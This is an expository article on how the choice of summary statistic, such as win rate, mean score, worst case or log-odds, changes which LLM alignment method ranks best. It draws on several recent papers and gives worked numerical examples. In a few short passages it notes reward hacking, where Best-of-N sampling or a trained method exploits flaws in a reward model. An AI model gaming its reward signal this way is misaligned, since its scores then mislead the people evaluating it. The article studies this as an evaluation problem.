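# How the choice of summary statistic changes which alignment method looks best

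## How judged responses become a ranking of methods

An alignment method is any change to a language model, during training or afterwards, that aims to make the model behave as its developers intend. Researchers compare alignment methods by applying each one to the same starting model, collecting responses to a set of prompts from each resulting model, and having people or another model judge the responses. A summary statistic reduces what can be many thousands of judgments to one number per method, and the published ranking orders the methods by that number. The most common statistics are the win rate, which is the share of comparisons that a method wins, and the mean score. Other statistics describe a method's worst responses, or the number of turns a conversation lasts before the model misbehaves. Two statistics computed from the same judgments can put different methods first.

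Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, offer a typical comparison. They trained two open models of about eight billion parameters, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. They compared direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model from such pairs without a separate reward model, with ten alternatives, including their own LSC-DPO. For each method they report two win rates on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, one raw and one that controls for the length of the answers, and a mean score from 1 to 10 on another benchmark, MT-Bench. LSC-DPO comes first or ties for first on all three measures for both models, but the ranking of the other methods depends on the measure. On Qwen3-8B, CPO ranks second by raw win rate and seventh by length-controlled win rate. On Llama3-8B, DPO and IPO have the same mean score, 6.6, though DPO's raw win rate of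 17.7% is about twice IPO's 8.5%. The difference between DPO and IPO may not be due to the statistic alone, because MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 also use different prompts.

### What a comparison consists of

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, break a preference comparison into a distribution of prompts, two competing generators of responses, and what they call a preference classifier, which gives the probability that the judge prefers one response to the other, given the prompt. The researcher chooses the prompts and the competitors, but the preference probabilities depend on the judge, and the researcher can only estimate them from samples. Every step involves chance, because a model may answer the same prompt well on one run and badly on the next, and a judge may give different verdicts on the same pair of responses.

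Judges either give a verdict between two responses or score each response on its own. A reward model, which is trained on preferences, always gives a score. Researchers process both kinds of output before reporting results. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes a common routine for verdicts. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, because judges tend to favour one position. If the two verdicts conflict, the researchers discard the pair. A model's win rate is its wins divided by the number of remaining pairs. Under this rule a tie helps neither model, whereas *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts it as half a win.

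Scoring a single response can also require a choice of summary statistic, because a judge model can give a distribution over possible scores that must be reduced to one number. This choice shapes the data before anyone averages over prompts. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares the mean, the median, the most probable score and the first percentile. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as judge and a scale of 99 levels, using the mean left 3% of comparisons tied, compared with 20% for the most probable score.

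A change of judge can also reorder methods, and it is easy to mistake for a change of statistic. *VC-Soup* (2026), a study of training one model on several values at once, evaluated methods by both reward-model scores and win rates with GPT-4 as the judge. It reports that one rival method, DPO-LW, could look competitive on the scores but still have a low win rate. Its explanation is that the reward models and GPT-4 had different standards, and that DPO-LW may have exploited quirks of the reward models. Because the judge and the statistic changed together, the disagreement can't be attributed to either one alone. Isolating the effect of the statistic requires holding the prompts, responses and judge fixed.

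With those fixed, a comparison produces a table with a row for each prompt, a column for each method and a score in each cell. Some researchers have stopped there. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Stanford's HELM benchmark, published a large grid of results for each model and left reducing it to a single number for future work. It noted that people with different values and circumstances might reasonably prefer different models. Most readers want a ranking, however, and HELM's own leaderboards soon included one.

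### The basic statistics

The mean score is the sum of a method's scores divided by their number. The median is the middle score, with half the scores below it and half above. A quantile generalises the median to any share, so the 10% quantile is the score below which a tenth of the responses fall. The limiting case is the lowest score, often called the worst case. Each of these statistics depends only on one method's column of the table.

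A win rate is the share of prompts on which one method's response beats another's, plus whatever credit the researcher gives for ties. Many studies compare every method with the same baseline model, so each method has one win rate. When studies compare the methods with each other, each method has one win rate per rival, and its mean win rate is the average of these. HELM's early leaderboards ranked models by mean win rate, which *InstructEval* (2023) describes as the fraction of a model's head-to-head comparisons, against all other models and across all tasks, in which it did better. The research company Prolific uses a similar measure for its HUMAINE leaderboard, the points a model could expect from one match against each of its 26 rivals, with one point for a win and half for a tie.

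Prolific derives those expected points from a statistical model of who beats whom, a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. The plain Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor *i* a single strength *s<sub>i</sub>* and makes the probability of a win depend only on the difference between strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

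Zhang and Ranganath give a numerical example. Suppose that X beats Y with probability 0.6 and Y beats Z with probability 0.7. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33. In the model, adding differences in strength multiplies the odds, so X must beat Z at odds of 3.5 to 1, a probability of about 0.778. The model therefore fixes how often X beats Z, not just which one usually wins, and real judges' choices may not match that rate.

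### Ten prompts and three winners

Suppose a judge scores three methods on the same ten prompts, from 0 to 10. Method A scores 0 on prompt 1 and 8 on the other nine. Method B scores 7 on every prompt. Method C scores 10 on the first five prompts and 5 on the last five.

| Method | Prompt 1 | Prompts 2–5 | Prompts 6–10 | Mean | Median | Lowest score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
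| A | 0 | 8 | 8 | 7.2 | **8** | 0 | **0.70** |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 | **7** | 0.30 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 5 | **7.5** | 7.5 | 5 | 0.50 |

C has the highest mean. Its scores add up to 75, against 72 for A and 70 for B. A's win rate against B is 0.9, because it beats B on every prompt except the first. A's win rate against C is 0.5, because it loses on prompts 1 to 5 and wins on prompts 6 to 10. B also has a win rate of 0.5 against C, with the same split of prompts. The mean win rate is therefore (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70 for A, (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.50 for C, and (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.30 for B. B is last on both mean score and mean win rate, but it has the best worst case because it never scores below 7.

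Each method is the best choice for a different purpose. Someone who will use a method for many prompts and wants the largest total of points should choose C. This treats a point as worth the same everywhere on the scale, so C's ten-point lead over A on prompt 1 can make up for three of its later three-point deficits. Someone who picks a prompt and a rival at random, and wants the best chance of having the better response, should choose A. How badly A failed on prompt 1 does not matter for that purpose. If A had scored 6 there instead of 0, every win rate would have stayed the same, but A's mean would have risen to 7.8, above C's. Someone for whom one terrible response outweighs any number of good ones should choose B.

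Even among cautious statistics, the choice affects which method looks best. B has the highest minimum score, but A has the highest lower quartile, the value below which a quarter of the scores fall. The lower quartile is 8 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C. A's single failure is only a tenth of its responses, so it determines A's minimum but not its lower quartile.

The mean win rate also depends on which other methods are in the table. If B is removed, A and C each have a win rate of 0.5 and A's lead disappears, although their responses and their means (7.2 and 7.5) have not changed. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025) ranks models by mean score on its new leaderboard, both because of this dependence and because small changes in a score can flip a win.

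The statistics would still disagree if we fitted a Bradley–Terry model. Because A beats B nine times in ten and B is level with C, the model's formula implies that A beats C nine times in ten, but A and C are level. The best-fitting strengths are therefore a compromise among the three pairs. Since every pair meets equally often, these strengths rank the methods in the same order as the mean win rates, which is A, then C, then B.

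### What the numbers estimate

The ten prompts matter only as a guide to the prompts that people will send later. In statistics, the estimand is the quantity one wants to know about the world, and the estimate is the number computed from the data. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with an imaginary clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. The new treatment has the higher survival rate in the trial, but calling it superior also assumes that the result applies to patients outside the trial and that three-year survival is the right criterion, as opposed to side effects or cost. The paper adds that nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, however many patients took part.

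The name of a statistic often leaves its estimand unclear. *Who's Winning?* (2026), a paper on clinical trials, defines the probability of a win as the chance that an outcome drawn at random under treatment is higher than one drawn at random under control:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sum_{t>s} p(t)\,q(s)$$

Here *p(t)* is the probability of outcome *t* under treatment, *q(s)* is the probability of outcome *s* under control, and the sum runs over the pairs in which *t* is higher. The formula pairs any treated outcome with any untreated one, so the two can come from different patients. The equivalent for alignment methods would compare A's response to one prompt with C's response to another. In the ten-prompt example, A wins such a comparison only when it scores 8 and C scores 5, which has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. C is slightly ahead when responses are paired at random, although the two methods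 are level when compared prompt by prompt. Both figures are win rates, so a reader has to know which one the researcher meant.

### Why more prompts would not help

An estimate from a small sample may be far from the quantity it estimates. This sampling error is a separate problem from the choice of statistic, though both can make a ranking unstable. In the example, C leads A by 0.3 points on average, but the gap varies so much from prompt to prompt that its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 1.3 points. Ten prompts are therefore too few to show which method has the higher mean. Now suppose that each prompt represents a tenth of everything users ask, and that the researcher tests 10,000 prompts drawn from the same mixture. The standard error of the gap in means falls to 0.04 points, and the standard error of A's 0.20 lead over C in mean win rate is below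 0.01. Chance can't plausibly explain either lead, so the two statistics still favor different methods in the larger sample.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) built sets of items with a known order of quality and checked how well judges recovered that order. It argues that if average scores from a rubric (a checklist of criteria) do not follow the intended order, more annotation will not correct the mismatch.

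In practice, sampling error is often the more pressing of the two problems. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, examined the ten highest-ranked systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. These systems are AI agents, not alignment methods, but the same statistics apply. Two of them solved 79.2% and 78.8% of the problems, a difference of two problems. Huang then changed the estimand, giving equal weight to each software repository instead of each problem, and checked which of the 45 pairs of systems had a clear winner, defined as a lead of at least 2 percentage points with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Only 5 pairs had a stable winner. In 39 the evidence was too weak or the lead too small, and in 1 the result depended on the choice of weights. The count of 1 probably understates how much the weights matter, because Huang's procedure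 checks precision first and classifies a pair as having weak evidence even if the weights would also have affected the result. Still, on a leaderboard this close, most of the order at the top would be uncertain under any statistic.

More prompts will reduce the sampling error, but the disagreement between A, B and C will remain until someone decides what the ranking is for. Researchers have made that decision differently. Zhang and Ranganath hold that a win rate is the only evaluation that preference data support without further assumptions. Stanford's leaderboard switched from win rates to mean scores. Low quantiles and averages of the worst outcomes may suit uses where one bad response can do serious harm, and the time until the first failure may suit long conversations. These positions differ on how much a tie should count, whether the methods have a single order, and whether scores on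 unlike prompts should be averaged together. How much the choice matters also depends on how often published rankings change when the statistic does.

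## The case for win rates

Most preference data contain no scores, only a record of which of two responses to a prompt someone picked. Zhang and Ranganath base their case for win rates on this fact. They prove that every evaluation of a language model that uses only the information in such data is a form of win rate. Other researchers prefer win rates because they distrust the scores that reward models produce.

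### Zhang and Ranganath's theorem

The theorem rests on two conditions. An evaluation is preference-consistent if a response counts for more the likelier the judge is to prefer it to the response it faces. An evaluation is prevalence-consistent if every combination of a prompt and two responses counts in proportion to how often it occurs. That frequency depends on how common the prompt is and how often each model gives that response. Proposition 3.3 of the paper states that an evaluation meets both conditions only if it has the form

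$$W_h(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_0}\Big[h\big(P(y\text{ beats }y'\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *π* is the model under evaluation, *π*<sub>0</sub> is an anchor model that supplies the opposing responses, and *h* is any increasing function. If *h* leaves the probability unchanged, the formula gives the ordinary win rate. Any other *h* gives a transformed win rate, in which some improvements in the chance of winning count for more than others.

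In the proof, prevalence-consistency makes the evaluation an average of values, one for each combination of prompt and responses, weighted by the combination's probability. Preference-consistency then requires each value to be an increasing function of the probability that the judge prefers the model's response. The proof covers only discrete distributions, which is enough for text because a response is a finite string of symbols.

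Other common measures break one of the conditions. Ranking accuracy, for example, is the share of pairs in a dataset for which a model assigns the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. A model could have perfect ranking accuracy if it gave each preferred response a probability of 0.002 and each rejected one 0.001, but put almost all its remaining probability on nonsense. Its users would rarely see the preferred responses, so the measure is not prevalence-consistent.

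A different problem with mean reward is that it needs a single score for each response, regardless of which response it is compared with. Preference data supply such scores only if they fit something like the Bradley–Terry model. If a judge usually prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no set of scores can rank the preferred response higher in all three pairs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* notes more generally that real comparisons may not follow a hidden quality score. A win rate does not require such a score. According to *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), researchers can estimate a win rate without the Bradley–Terry model as long as the data reveal the preference probabilities for the kinds of responses the two models give.

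### What the theorem leaves to the researcher

The theorem takes the prompts and the anchor model as given. It applies equally to a win rate against a weak anchor on trivia questions and to one against a strong anchor on medical questions, and these may rank methods differently. A researcher who cares about rare but dangerous requests can include more of them among the prompts. The researcher can't reweight the responses in the same way, because prevalence-consistency requires weighting each response by how often the model gives it. A disastrous response that appears once in a thousand draws therefore gets a weight of one thousandth. This rule is reasonable for measuring typical quality, but someone concerned with disasters could reject it without misunderstanding the data.

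The theorem also covers only the information in preference data. A researcher may know more, such as whether a program ran or how badly an error would harm a patient. Zhang and Ranganath's result shows what an evaluation can use without such information, but gives no reason to ignore it when it is available.

Even when preferences are the only data, the theorem does not determine *h*. Suppose that method D beats the anchor with probability 0.6 on every prompt, while method E beats it with probability 0.99 on half the prompts and 0.15 on the other half. The ordinary win rate is 0.60 for D and 0.57 for E. If *h* is instead the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 counts as a larger gain than a rise from 0.5 to 0.9. D's value is then 0.41 and E's is 1.43, so the order reverses. Both evaluations satisfy the theorem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds version equals the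 average reward up to a constant, so a mean score can be a win rate in this broad sense.

Zhang and Ranganath show that if the Bradley–Terry model holds, every *h* has the same optimum. With a single scale of quality, the same response is best against any opponent, so a model that always gives this response maximizes every version of the win rate. But D and E are not optimal, and neither are the methods that researchers compare in practice, so different choices of *h* may still rank them differently. In the paper's experiments, no choice of *h* consistently came out ahead.

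The ordinary win rate has a practical advantage over the transformed ones. If a judge gives one verdict on a pair, recorded as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, that verdict is correct on average as an estimate of *p*. It can't be used to estimate the log-odds, which are infinite at 0 and 1. A transformed win rate needs either many verdicts on the same pair or a judge that reports trustworthy probabilities. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) made progress toward such judges by training models to predict how human preferences divide, and tested them on 900 prompts answered by two versions of Google's Gemma model. The win rates that the trained judges predicted were closer to those from human votes.

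### Scores that are meaningful only in comparison

Averaging a reward model's scores is open to the objection that the scores may have no meaning on their own. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, using the Bradley–Terry model, and this training depends only on the difference between the two scores. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, ask why a model designed for games among many players should be able to turn such sparse comparisons into reward values. They also give the practice some theoretical support by working out how fast the estimates converge.

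Raman, Asi and Kale (2026) chose the evaluation statistic in *AdaBoN* with this problem in mind. They study Best-of-N sampling, an alignment method that doesn't change the model's weights. The model draws N responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Because some prompts benefit more than others from extra draws, AdaBoN divides its draws unevenly among prompts. In the main experiments, it had 600 draws for a batch of five prompts. It first drew 90 responses to each prompt and used their scores to estimate how much further draws would help. It then gave the remaining 150 draws to the prompts with the largest estimated gains.

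AdaBoN picks this allocation to maximize expected reward, but Raman and colleagues evaluate it by its batch win rate. For each batch, they add up the best score on each of the five prompts and compare this total with the total from splitting the same budget evenly. The batch win rate is the probability that AdaBoN's total is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. They chose it over the expected total because the outputs of reward models are "often only meaningful comparatively". Across 12 combinations of language model and reward model, tested on 50 batches of prompts from AlpacaEval, the median batch win rate ranged from 0.54 to 0.62.

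This statistic depends on the scores more than its justification suggests. Within a batch, a gain of three points on one prompt still outweighs losses of one point on two others. Adding a constant to every score on one prompt would not affect the comparison, because it would change both totals equally. But if the reward model's scores were more widely spread on one prompt than on the rest, that prompt could determine the result for the whole batch. A separate win rate for each prompt, which the paper also reports, avoids this problem.

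Another way to avoid it is to have a judge compare the final responses directly. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) does this for several methods that choose among sampled responses, using 100 prompts from each of three datasets. A language model judges each pair in both orders, and a pair with conflicting verdicts counts as half a win. The headline statistic therefore does not use the size of reward scores, although reward or preference models may still have helped to select the responses.

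### Best-of-N under expected reward and under win rate

The choice of statistic has also changed a theoretical verdict on Best-of-N. In the worked examples of *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), Best-of-N comes close to the highest win rate possible for a given distance from the original model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) then found it suboptimal under expected reward in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. Sriraman and Block (2026) found it optimal under win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Adam Block co-wrote the 2025 and 2026 papers.

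In both analyses, the method must choose among responses from a base model using an imperfect reward model, without access to the responses' true rewards. The measure in both is worst-case regret, which is the furthest the method can fall short of some better comparison model.

Huang and colleagues assume that the reward model's squared error is small on average over the base model's responses. Write *ε* for the square root of that average. They also define a coverage coefficient *C*, which is large if the comparison model favors responses that the base model rarely gives. They prove that no method can guarantee a regret below the order of √*C* · *ε*. For Best-of-N, leaving out logarithms and the range of the rewards, their bound is

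$$\text{regret in expected reward}\;\lesssim\;\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an excellent response. The second term rises, because the reward model has more chances to overrate a poor one, which is known as reward hacking. The best compromise is an N near (*C*/*ε*)<sup>2/3</sup>, which makes the regret proportional to *ε*<sup>2/3</sup>. The paper proves that Best-of-N cannot improve on this exponent in general. If *ε* is 0.001 and *C* is a small constant, the best possible regret is on the order of 0.001, but Best-of-N's is on the order of 0.01.

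InferenceTimePessimism, an algorithm from the same paper, does reach the lower limit. It caps how much a high estimated reward can raise the chance of choosing a rare response, and its guarantee does not get worse as N grows. Best-of-N can also come within a logarithmic factor of the optimal rate in *ε* under the stronger assumption that no response is more than a fixed number of times likelier under the comparison model than under the base model. Huang and colleagues expect that number to be very large in general, which would make the guarantee weak.

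Sriraman and Block replace both the statistic and the assumption about the reward model. They argue that if people only ever compare responses, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the order it implies. They add that multiplying every score by ten would change the squared error without changing a single choice that Best-of-N makes. Their measure of error, written here as *δ*, is the share of pairs of base-model responses that the reward model and the true reward put in different orders. A pair counts as half an error if only one of the two has a tie. In place of *C* they use a quantity *E<sub>M</sub>*, the part of the comparison model's probability that exceeds *M* times the base model's. Their bound for Best-of-N, measured by win rate against the base model, is

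$$\text{regret in win rate}\;\lesssim\;N\,\delta\,\log(1/\delta)+E_{N/\log(1/\delta)}$$

Again one term rises with N and the other falls. This time, however, they prove that every method has a worst-case regret at least on the order of the smallest value of *Mδ* + *E<sub>M</sub>* over all *M*. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches this lower bound up to the logarithm. The proof assumes that no single response has positive probability, which is never true of text but may be a fair approximation for long responses.

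Reward hacking still occurs under win rate if N is too large. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that picks at random from the top 1/*M* of the sampled responses, so that drawing more samples does no harm. They also prove that when the goal is to win comparisons, the type of regularization behind InferenceTimePessimism, which is optimal for expected reward, can have a regret arbitrarily many times that of this variant.

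The reversal happens mainly because rare responses with very high rewards barely affect a win rate. Suppose a base model gives a response with a reward of 100 once in 1,000 draws, and the rewards of its other responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One method always returns a response with a reward of 1, and another always returns a response with a reward of 100. Their win rates against the base model are 0.999 and 0.9995, but their expected rewards are 1 and 100. The worst cases that make Best-of-N suboptimal under expected reward depend on these rare, high-reward responses.

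Sriraman and Block's proofs do not fully support their suggestion that the earlier finding is an artifact of its assumptions. Their appendix shows that a small *δ* does not guarantee a small regret in expected reward, and that a small squared error does not guarantee a small *δ*. The earlier analysis addresses the more useful question if the 100 points stand for something real, such as money saved, and the later one does if they are only a by-product of fitting a reward model to comparisons.

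The choice of statistic does not affect the ranking when each response is either right or wrong and ties count as half. A method that is right with probability *p* then has a win rate of ½ + (*p* − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/2 against a base model that is right with probability *p*<sub>0</sub>, so ranking by win rate is the same as ranking by accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that Best-of-N eventually lost accuracy as N grew on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its win rate would also have fallen.

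The favorable result is also weaker when the baseline is not the model that generated the samples, as is usually the case in benchmarks. AlpacaEval, for instance, has used GPT-4 as its baseline. Sriraman and Block extend their bound to other baselines, but the error term grows by a factor *L*, the largest ratio between the baseline's probability of giving a response and the base model's. *L* could be very large for a strong baseline and a weak base model.

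### Mean win rate and average rank

If every method is compared with every other on every task, ranking methods by mean win rate is the same as ranking them by average rank. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) derive this result in *fev-bench*, a benchmark for forecasting models.

Take *M* methods and one task, which may be a single prompt. Suppose that *b* methods do better than a given method and *t* methods tie with it. Its rank is 1 + *b* + *t*/2, since tied methods share the average of the places they occupy. The other *M* − 1 − *b* − *t* methods do worse. With ties counted as half, the method's win rate on the task is

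$$\frac{(M-1-b-t)+t/2}{M-1}\;=\;1-\frac{b+t/2}{M-1}\;=\;1-\frac{\text{rank}-1}{M-1}$$

Averaging both sides over the tasks gives the same relation between mean win rate and average rank, so the method with the lowest average rank has the highest mean win rate. In the ten-prompt example, method A came first five times, second four times and third once. Its average rank is therefore 1.6, and its mean win rate is 1 − (1.6 − 1)/2 = 0.70, as in the table.

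Adding up ranks is also a voting rule, the Borda count, which *What are the best systems?* (2022) uses to combine the rankings of language systems on different tasks. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes that average win rates resemble the Borda count. Someone who trusts average ranks therefore has no separate reason to distrust mean win rates when the comparisons are complete.

Win rate and average rank can order methods differently when some methods are not compared on every task. A method ranked second on a task has a win rate of 0 there if two methods were compared and 0.9 if eleven were. Even with complete comparisons, as *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out, a model's win rate can fall while its own scores stay the same, because a competitor trained for one of the tasks and overtook it.

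### Narrow wins and large ones

The most common complaint about win rates is that a narrow win counts as much as a large one. Shchur and colleagues raise this problem themselves, so they also report a skill score, which measures how much a model reduces the average error of a simple baseline. In their results, AutoETS, an automated statistical method, had a mean win rate of 33.0% on probabilistic forecasts, against 19.6% for the baseline, which repeats the values from the previous season. Yet the average error of AutoETS was about 27% higher than the baseline's, presumably because AutoETS did better on most tasks but made very large errors on a few.

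Defenders of win rates can reply that a choice between two responses, unlike a forecasting error, has no size. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues agree that a choice conveys only the direction of a preference. They consider its strength important for decisions under uncertainty, which supports the complaint. But they also find strength hard to measure, because proxies such as response times and annotator agreement are noisy and reflect other factors. A mean score has the same problem if a reward model inferred the scores from the same choices.

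The complaint also applies more to single verdicts than to averages of many. If judges split almost evenly on close pairs and agree on lopsided ones, a close pair contributes about 0.5 to the win rate and a lopsided pair contributes nearly 1. *Judging with Confidence* defines the win rate this way, as an average of preference probabilities. This argument does not apply to a win rate that compares two fixed scores, like the one Sriraman and Block analyze, because the higher score gets the full point however small the gap.

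Researchers can also report the size of an advantage without trusting the units of a reward model. Raman and colleagues estimate that AdaBoN can compete with an evenly split budget up to about 20% larger than its own. That figure measures the advantage in computation, which has a known cost, but it still relies on the reward model to determine which method wins.

None of these replies shows that agreement among judges measures how much a difference matters. The win rate on a pair of responses is 1 if all judges prefer the one without a spelling mistake, and it is also 1 if they all prefer the one without a dangerous error in a drug dose. To treat the two cases differently, a researcher needs to know how much each error matters, and a choice between two responses does not record that.

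## The case for mean scores

A mean score can record how much better one response is than another, which a win rate can't. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that alignment researchers collect the wrong kind of data, using an example with three comparisons. One model wins two of them on wording, and the other wins the third by correcting a dangerous medical error. The paper values the correction at 100 and each improvement in wording at 0.2, so the second model leads by 99.6 points in total despite a win rate of one third.

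### What comparisons leave out

Whitfill and Slocum prove that a training procedure cannot always select the best model if it learns only which of two responses is better. Suppose two models differ on just two prompts, and each gives the better response to one of them. One developer cares mostly about the first prompt and another mostly about the second. Both developers would label every pair of responses the same way, so the procedure receives the same data from both and must choose the same model. That choice is wrong for one of them, however large the dataset is.

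A second theorem in the paper supports the mean directly. It concerns a developer whose preferences among models are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Independence means that if the developer prefers one model to another, mixing both with the same third model in the same proportions does not change the preference. The developer's preferences meet these four conditions exactly when they match the ranking of models by the average of some score, taken over prompts and responses. Someone who judges a model by the average of its worst tenth of responses must therefore reject at least one condition. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable score exists, not that any reward model or judge computes it.

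To measure the sizes of differences, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. The researchers chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a rating of 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as a rating of 1. This took the labelers roughly 6–10% longer than picking the better response would have.

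In one experiment, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could also say which model they preferred overall. DPO, using only the labelers' choices between responses, favored the preferred model in 83.3% of 401 cases. A version that used the payments, which reflect the size of each preference, did so in 90.3%. The two versions disagreed in 48 cases, about one in eight. In those cases, the version using payments favored the preferred model 91.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the version using only choices. (These figures add up to more than 100% because some labelers were indifferent.)

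Whitfill and Slocum then trained full language models on the two kinds of data. On held-out comparisons, the DPO model gave the preferred response 51.1% of the time and the payment-trained model 51.6%. When they weighted each comparison by the stated payment, the figures were 52.8% and 56.7%. That weighting suits a model trained on payments, but the payment-trained model also led, 49.0% to 46.0%, when they weighted comparisons by importance as judged by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On purely stylistic differences, the DPO model did better, 66.7% to 55.6%.

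### Average reward as average log-odds

Most researchers have no stated payments. Their scores come from a reward model trained on comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show what the average of such scores measures. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, the Bradley–Terry formula makes the log-odds of a win equal to the difference in rewards:

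$$\ln\frac{P(y\text{ beats }y'\mid x)}{1-P(y\text{ beats }y'\mid x)}=r(x,y)-r(x,y')$$

Now let *y* come from the method under evaluation and *y′* from a fixed baseline, and average both sides over prompts and responses:

$$\text{mean log-odds of winning}=\text{mean reward of the method}-\text{mean reward of the baseline}$$

The last term is the same for every method, so ranking methods by mean reward is the same as ranking them by mean log-odds.

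In the previous section, method D beats the baseline with probability 0.60 on every prompt, while method E does so with probability 0.99 on half the prompts and 0.15 on the rest. D has the higher win rate, but E has the higher mean log-odds, 1.43 (the average of 4.60 and −1.73) to D's 0.41. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, E's mean reward is therefore about 1.02 points higher than D's.

Replacing D with E lowers the probability of winning by 0.45 on half the prompts and raises it by 0.39 on the other half, so the win rate falls. The log-odds of winning fall by 2.14 on the first half and rise by 4.19 on the second, so their mean rises. Both statistics increase when the probability of winning rises on any one prompt, but they differ in how large a gain on one prompt is needed to offset a loss on another.

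Under Bradley–Terry, all versions of the win rate share an optimum, where every prompt gets the best available response and no gain on one prompt has to be weighed against a loss on another. Real methods fall well short of that optimum, so how a statistic weighs gains against losses affects their ranking. Zhang and Ranganath trained models on OpenAssistant, a dataset that ranks responses on a single scale, using three objectives that would have the same optimum without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Even with the weakest penalty they tried, and with preference probabilities from the same judge that evaluated the results, the trained models' win rates over the starting model were only 50%, 52% and 59%, with standard errors of about 3 points. Whitfill and Slocum observed these trade-offs directly during a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the 100 validation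 examples they tracked rose above its initial value.

E's advantage depends heavily on a probability near 1. If E won with probability 0.90 instead of 0.99 on its good half, its mean log-odds would be 0.23, and D would lead on both statistics. The two methods have equal mean log-odds when that probability is about 0.93. Telling 0.90 from 0.99 takes many verdicts, since a response with a true win probability of 0.90 will win ten comparisons in a row about a third of the time. Preference datasets typically contain one verdict per pair, so the reward model has to estimate the difference from other prompts and responses.

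Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues warn that log-odds give small gains in win probability near certainty as much weight as larger gains around 50%, which may be undesirable. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two responses that beat a good reference response with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. People would see little difference between them, and a learned reward model probably could not tell them apart reliably. Yet their rewards differ by 2.3 points, slightly more than the gap between responses that win 50% and 90% of the time.

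These examples weaken the argument from grave failures when the scores come from comparisons. A reward gap measures how consistently judges prefer one response, not how much the difference matters, so mean reward is a poor measure of importance. Whitfill and Slocum found that a model trained on payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices under Bradley–Terry. The argument for means is stronger for scores that record importance directly, such as payments, costs or a carefully defined scale of harm.

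### Units, drift and ceilings

Some arbitrary choices in scoring don't change how models rank by mean score. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two sets of scores always give models the same ranking by mean if and only if one set can be obtained from the other by multiplying every score by the same positive number and then adding a constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose one method leads another by 2 points on one prompt and trails by 1 on a second. Adding 50 to every score on the second prompt leaves the first method ahead, but tripling the scores on that prompt puts it behind, because it then trails there by 3.

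When every method answers the same prompts, an arbitrary shift in all the scores on a prompt doesn't affect a comparison of means, but a difference in spread between prompts does. *InfAlign* (2024) plotted reward scores against ranks for 100 responses to each of ten prompts, and found that the same gap in score could mean a large change in rank on one prompt and a small one on another. The scale may be stretched on some prompts, or the responses to some prompts may really differ more in quality, and we can't tell which from ranks alone.

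Averaging over several judges has the same problem, because one judge may use more of the scale than another. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) puts the judges' scores on a common scale before adding them. It notes that converting scores to ranks is not enough to justify adding them, and that scores without a meaningful unit need to be calibrated against a common target.

A judge's scale can also shift between methods. If a judge overrates every method by the same amount, the means are too high but their order is correct. If it overrates long answers and one method writes longer answers, the order may be wrong as well. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) distinguish between getting the means right and getting their order right. They tested five language model systems on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and treated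 scores from OpenAI's GPT-5 as the truth. Across 50 repetitions, none of the 95% confidence intervals they computed from a cheaper judge's raw scores contained the true mean.

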